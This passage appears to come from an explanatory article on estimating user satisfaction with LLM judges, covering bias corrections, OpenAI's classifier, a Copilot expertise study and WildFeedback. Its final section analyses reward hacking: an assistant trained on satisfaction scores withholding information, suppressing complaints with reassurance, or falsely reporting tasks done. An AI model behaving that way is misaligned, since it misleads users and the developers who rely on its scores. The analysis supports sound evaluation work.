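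Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case like this with real models. Mistral Large judged the models' answers to biology exam questions whose correct answers were known. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts made it appear 12.7 points less accurate. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened this apparent gap to 33 points. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

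Small differences in a judge's errors matter most when a company compares similar versions of an assistant. In the example above, a real difference of one percentage point in dissatisfaction changes the reported rate by half a point. Raising Se from 0.60 to 0.65 has the same effect, and so does lowering Sp by less than 0.006. Specificity matters more because nine in ten users are satisfied, so a slightly higher false-alarm rate adds many flags. This may be one reason judges in *GAUGE* had trouble ranking nearly equal agents.

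### Correcting with a random sample of ratings

To estimate Se and Sp, a company needs some users' own ratings to compare with the judge's labels. If those users are a random sample, their ratings also estimate the dissatisfaction rate directly, and the judge can make that estimate more precise. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this as follows:

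estimate = share dissatisfied in the sample + λ × (judge's rate for everyone − judge's rate for the sample).

Suppose 11% of the sampled users say they were dissatisfied. The judge flags 17% of the sampled conversations but 15% of all conversations, which suggests that dissatisfied users are slightly overrepresented in the sample. The original method uses λ = 1 and lowers the estimate by the full two points, to 9%. A later version, PPI++, chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For this judge, λ would be about 0.35 and the estimate would be 10.3%.

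The table compares the methods for a true rate of 10%, with 1,000 random ratings and 100,000 judged conversations. The standard errors are calculated from the judge's sensitivity of 0.6 and specificity of 0.9.

| Method | Typical random error, in percentage points | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.11 | 5 points too high |
| Ratings alone | 0.95 | None |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2.06 | None |
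| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 1.13 | None |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.35 | 0.86 | None |

The Rogan–Gladen correction is less than half as precise as ignoring the judge and averaging the users' ratings. Even the best method improves on that average only slightly, as much as collecting about 200 more ratings would. A better judge, whose labels correlated at 0.7 with users' ratings, would help as much as collecting roughly another 1,000 ratings. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the two kinds of correction and also finds PPI++ more precise.

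A weak judge is more useful where there are no new ratings, such as when a company compares two versions of its assistant every week. With 100,000 conversations for each version, the judge could reliably detect a real difference of one percentage point, which 1,000 ratings for each version could not. But the company would have to assume that Se and Sp were the same for both versions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) made the same kind of assumption when it used a judge to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. The researchers measured the judge's error rates on pairs that included AI reviews and assumed that the same rates applied to pairs of human reviews, which they describe as a plausible but untested assumption.

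PPI++ avoids that assumption by using separate ratings for each version. In Fiedler's biology test, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs widely between models. Passing these checks does not guarantee a correct result. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's J did not clearly differ between them, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

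### When users choose whether to rate

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are easier to collect than a random sample, but correcting the judge's estimate with them can preserve their bias. The resulting error can be large. In the earlier example, 30% of 10,000 users are dissatisfied, but only 240 users rate their conversations, and 30 of those (12.5%) are dissatisfied. Suppose the judge flags every user who complains in writing, which is 12.5% of those who rate and 11.9% of all users.

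Prediction-powered inference would estimate dissatisfaction at about 12%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give 11.5%, because two-thirds of the dissatisfied raters complained in writing and the company would wrongly assume that other dissatisfied users complain as often. Both estimates are far below 30%, and collecting ten times as many thumbs ratings would make them more precise but no more accurate.

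Even when a company invites a random sample of users to rate their conversations, those who decline can bias the result. If 200 of 1,000 invited users answer and 20 of them are dissatisfied, the rate among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 2% to 82%. The extremes are unlikely, but the answers alone can't rule them out. The company could raise the response rate with payments or reminders, and check whether people who answered late were less satisfied than those who answered at once.

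### OpenAI's interaction-quality classifier

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, applied a satisfaction judge to one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. The judge was GPT-5, with a prompt that OpenAI has not published. It looked at the user's next message, if there was one, and labelled the interaction Good, Bad or Unknown. Good interactions were about three times as common as Bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025.

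To protect privacy, the researchers did not read ChatGPT users' messages, so they tested the classifier on 149 messages from WildChat. The classifier's kappa with the most common label from three annotators was only 0.14, and the annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.20. Annotators saw the user's messages but not the assistant's reply, which may have made the task harder.

A comparison with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is more informative because they came from ChatGPT users themselves. Of about 60,000 rated replies that were followed by another message, 86% got a thumbs-up. Good labels were 9.5 times as common as Bad labels after a thumbs-up, and about as common after a thumbs-down. By these figures, more than half of the interactions labelled Bad followed a thumbs-up. The classifier detects dissatisfaction, but a Bad label is weak evidence that a particular user was dissatisfied.

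If Unknown labels are excluded, the thumbs ratings imply a sensitivity of about 0.5 and a specificity of about 0.905. The table shows the published ratios corrected with these values, and also the result if sensitivity among all users were 0.8.

| Interactions | Good for each Bad | Share Bad | Corrected, Se = 0.5 | Corrected, Se = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, late 2024 | About 3 | 25% | 38% | 22% |
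| All, July 2025 | Just over 4 | 20% | 26% | 15% |
| Self-expression | Just over 7 | 13% | 7% | 4% |
| Technical help | 2.7 | 27% | 43% | 25% |
| Multimedia | 1.7 | 37% | 68% | 39% |

None of the corrected rates is a trustworthy estimate, because the thumbs ratings came from users who chose to click. But the large difference between the last two columns shows how little one can infer about the actual share of dissatisfied users from the ratio of Good to Bad.

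The improvement over time is more likely to be real even if the judge is biased, because a false improvement would require the classifier to start labeling more leniently or users to become more polite. A change in what people used ChatGPT for probably explains little of it. Requests for information or advice, which received better labels than other messages, grew from about 46% to 52% of usage between July 2024 and June 2025. Even if 30% of other messages were labeled Bad, compared with 15% of these requests, this shift would lower the overall share of Bad labels by less than one percentage point. But newer models might have elicited more thanks without helping more, and the classifier can't distinguish that from real improvement.

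The ranking of topics is less certain. Someone making an image may write "make the sky darker" as a normal next step, and someone discussing a personal problem may reply warmly out of habit, so the classifier could have different error rates for multimedia and self-expression. The finding that users were happier with information and advice is better supported, because Chatterji and colleagues report the same pattern in direct user feedback.

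### Expertise on Copilot

*Speaking the Right Language*, published in February 2025, uses satisfaction scores to explain why some conversations go better than others. The study covers 25,033 English conversations with Copilot from June 2024. GPT-4 rated the user's expertise from their messages and the assistant's from its replies, on a five-level scale from novice to expert, and gave each conversation a SPUR satisfaction score.

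About 64% of users were rated novices, and the assistant was rated proficient or expert in 77% of conversations. Satisfaction fell as the user's expertise rose above the assistant's, and the average score was negative once the gap reached one level. The gap accounted for 11% of the variation in scores among these conversations. The correlation between the gap and satisfaction was −0.29 for complex tasks and −0.04 for simple ones.

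Three of the researchers checked the expertise ratings on 150 conversations. They used three levels because people found five hard to distinguish, and agreement was at least 70%. They did not report checking the SPUR scores this way.

Random errors in the score would weaken this result, not create it, so the real relationship would be stronger than the published one. The greater danger is that the same mistakes affect both measures. If the assistant gives a muddled answer, GPT-4 may rate the assistant as a novice and also mark the conversation down for errors or irrelevant information, whether or not the user minded.

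The distribution of ratings suggests another explanation. GPT-4 rated 17.3% of assistants as novices but only 5.4% as beginners or intermediates. A single model is unlikely to have that many novice and expert conversations with so few in between. Many of the "novice" replies may therefore have been refusals, requests for clarification or failed answers. If so, the study would show that people dislike getting no useful answer, but it would provide little evidence about expertise.

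A biased judge would not affect the study's finding on engagement, because the researchers measured engagement by counting the user's words. Users at each level of expertise tended to write more when the assistant's expertise matched theirs. That result still depends on the expertise ratings, and longer messages give a user more chances to look knowledgeable. Replacing the SPUR scores with thumbs ratings would be a simple way to test the main finding. An experiment that randomly varied the assistant's level of detail would be better, since all the current results are correlations.

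### Choosing training data

Shi and colleagues used satisfaction labels to build WildFeedback, a collection of 20,281 pairs of replies for training assistants. GPT-4 found messages in which WildChat users expressed dissatisfaction, then summarised what those users wanted. In the main version, the reply that had displeased the user became the rejected reply in the pair. GPT-4 wrote the preferred reply, using the summary and an instruction to be safe. For example, if a user had asked for a shorter answer, GPT-4 would write one.

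Missing half of the dissatisfied messages matters less for building training pairs than for estimating the rate of dissatisfaction. If the messages GPT-4 finds are representative, the main effect is fewer pairs. A false alarm does more harm because it trains the model to avoid a reply that the user liked. According to the annotators, about one in six of GPT-4's dissatisfied labels was wrong.

The messages it finds probably aren't representative. About half of the dissatisfaction that annotators identified was requests for revision or repeated questions, so the training data mostly reflect users who stayed and asked for something better, and include nothing from users who gave up without saying so. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their data over-represent negative feedback, and that some users' preferences, such as for unfiltered answers, may be harmful.

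Training on WildFeedback raised Phi 3's score from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares replies. This result doesn't depend on the satisfaction labels being accurate, but it doesn't show that they caused the gain either, since the model was learning from replies by the much stronger GPT-4. Training Phi 3 on GPT-4's replies to prompts from another collection, UltraFeedback, raised its score to 32.5%. Llama 3 scored 34.2% with WildFeedback and 32.2% with UltraFeedback, and Qwen 2 scored 39.4% and 40.6%. The users' feedback therefore seems to have added little on this benchmark.

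On a test built from WildChat users' stated preferences, Llama 3 trained on WildFeedback beat the version trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5% of comparisons and lost in 38.8%. GPT-4 again judged the comparisons. No users rated the trained models' replies, so the claim that these models satisfy users better still needs testing.

### When the score becomes the target

WildFeedback uses complaints to find replies worth improving. A developer could also reward the assistant directly for high satisfaction scores. The assistant would then learn to produce the cues associated with satisfaction, so those cues would no longer indicate it.

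Suppose two users ask different assistants how to renew a passport. The first assistant explains the form, the fee and the photo in a single reply, and the user says thanks. The second explains only the form, so the user has to ask about the fee and the photo. Both users end up with the same information. SPUR might score the two conversations as follows (the numbers are invented).

| SAT item | Everything at once | One piece at a time |
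|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 4 | 4 |
| No Frustration | 5 | 5 |
| Follow-up | 0 | 6 |
| Engagement | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 19 |

Before training, follow-up questions may have been more common among satisfied users, but rewarding them creates an incentive for the assistant to leave out information that users then have to ask for. Rewarding thanks and praise could also make the assistant worse at following safety rules, since much of the praise in the LMSYS conversations came after attempts to get around those rules.

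Training can therefore change the judge's error rates as well as the users' satisfaction. Suppose the old assistant left 10% of users dissatisfied and the judge reported 15%, as before. The new assistant leaves 15% dissatisfied, but its reassuring manner discourages complaints and encourages thanks. If Se falls to 0.2 and Sp rises to 0.95, the judge reports

0.15 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.05 ≈ 7%.

The reported rate has halved while the true rate has risen by half. The old correction would give about −5%, which is impossible, so the developer would at least notice a problem. A smaller change could produce a believable number that was just as misleading.

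These examples show what the incentives favour, but how strongly a real model would respond is unknown. WildFeedback doesn't test this, because the researchers never rewarded a model for users' reactions to its own replies. Their method is also less exposed to the problem, since a user's thanks don't make a reply preferred. But if a developer repeated the process with conversations from each new model, the data would contain fewer and fewer examples of failures that users don't complain about, such as a false report that a task is done.

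A developer who trains an assistant on a judge's satisfaction scores would need to keep some evidence out of training, such as ratings from a fresh random sample of users and checks of whether their tasks were done. If the judge's scores rise after training and those measures don't, the assistant has probably learned to raise the scores without satisfying users better.
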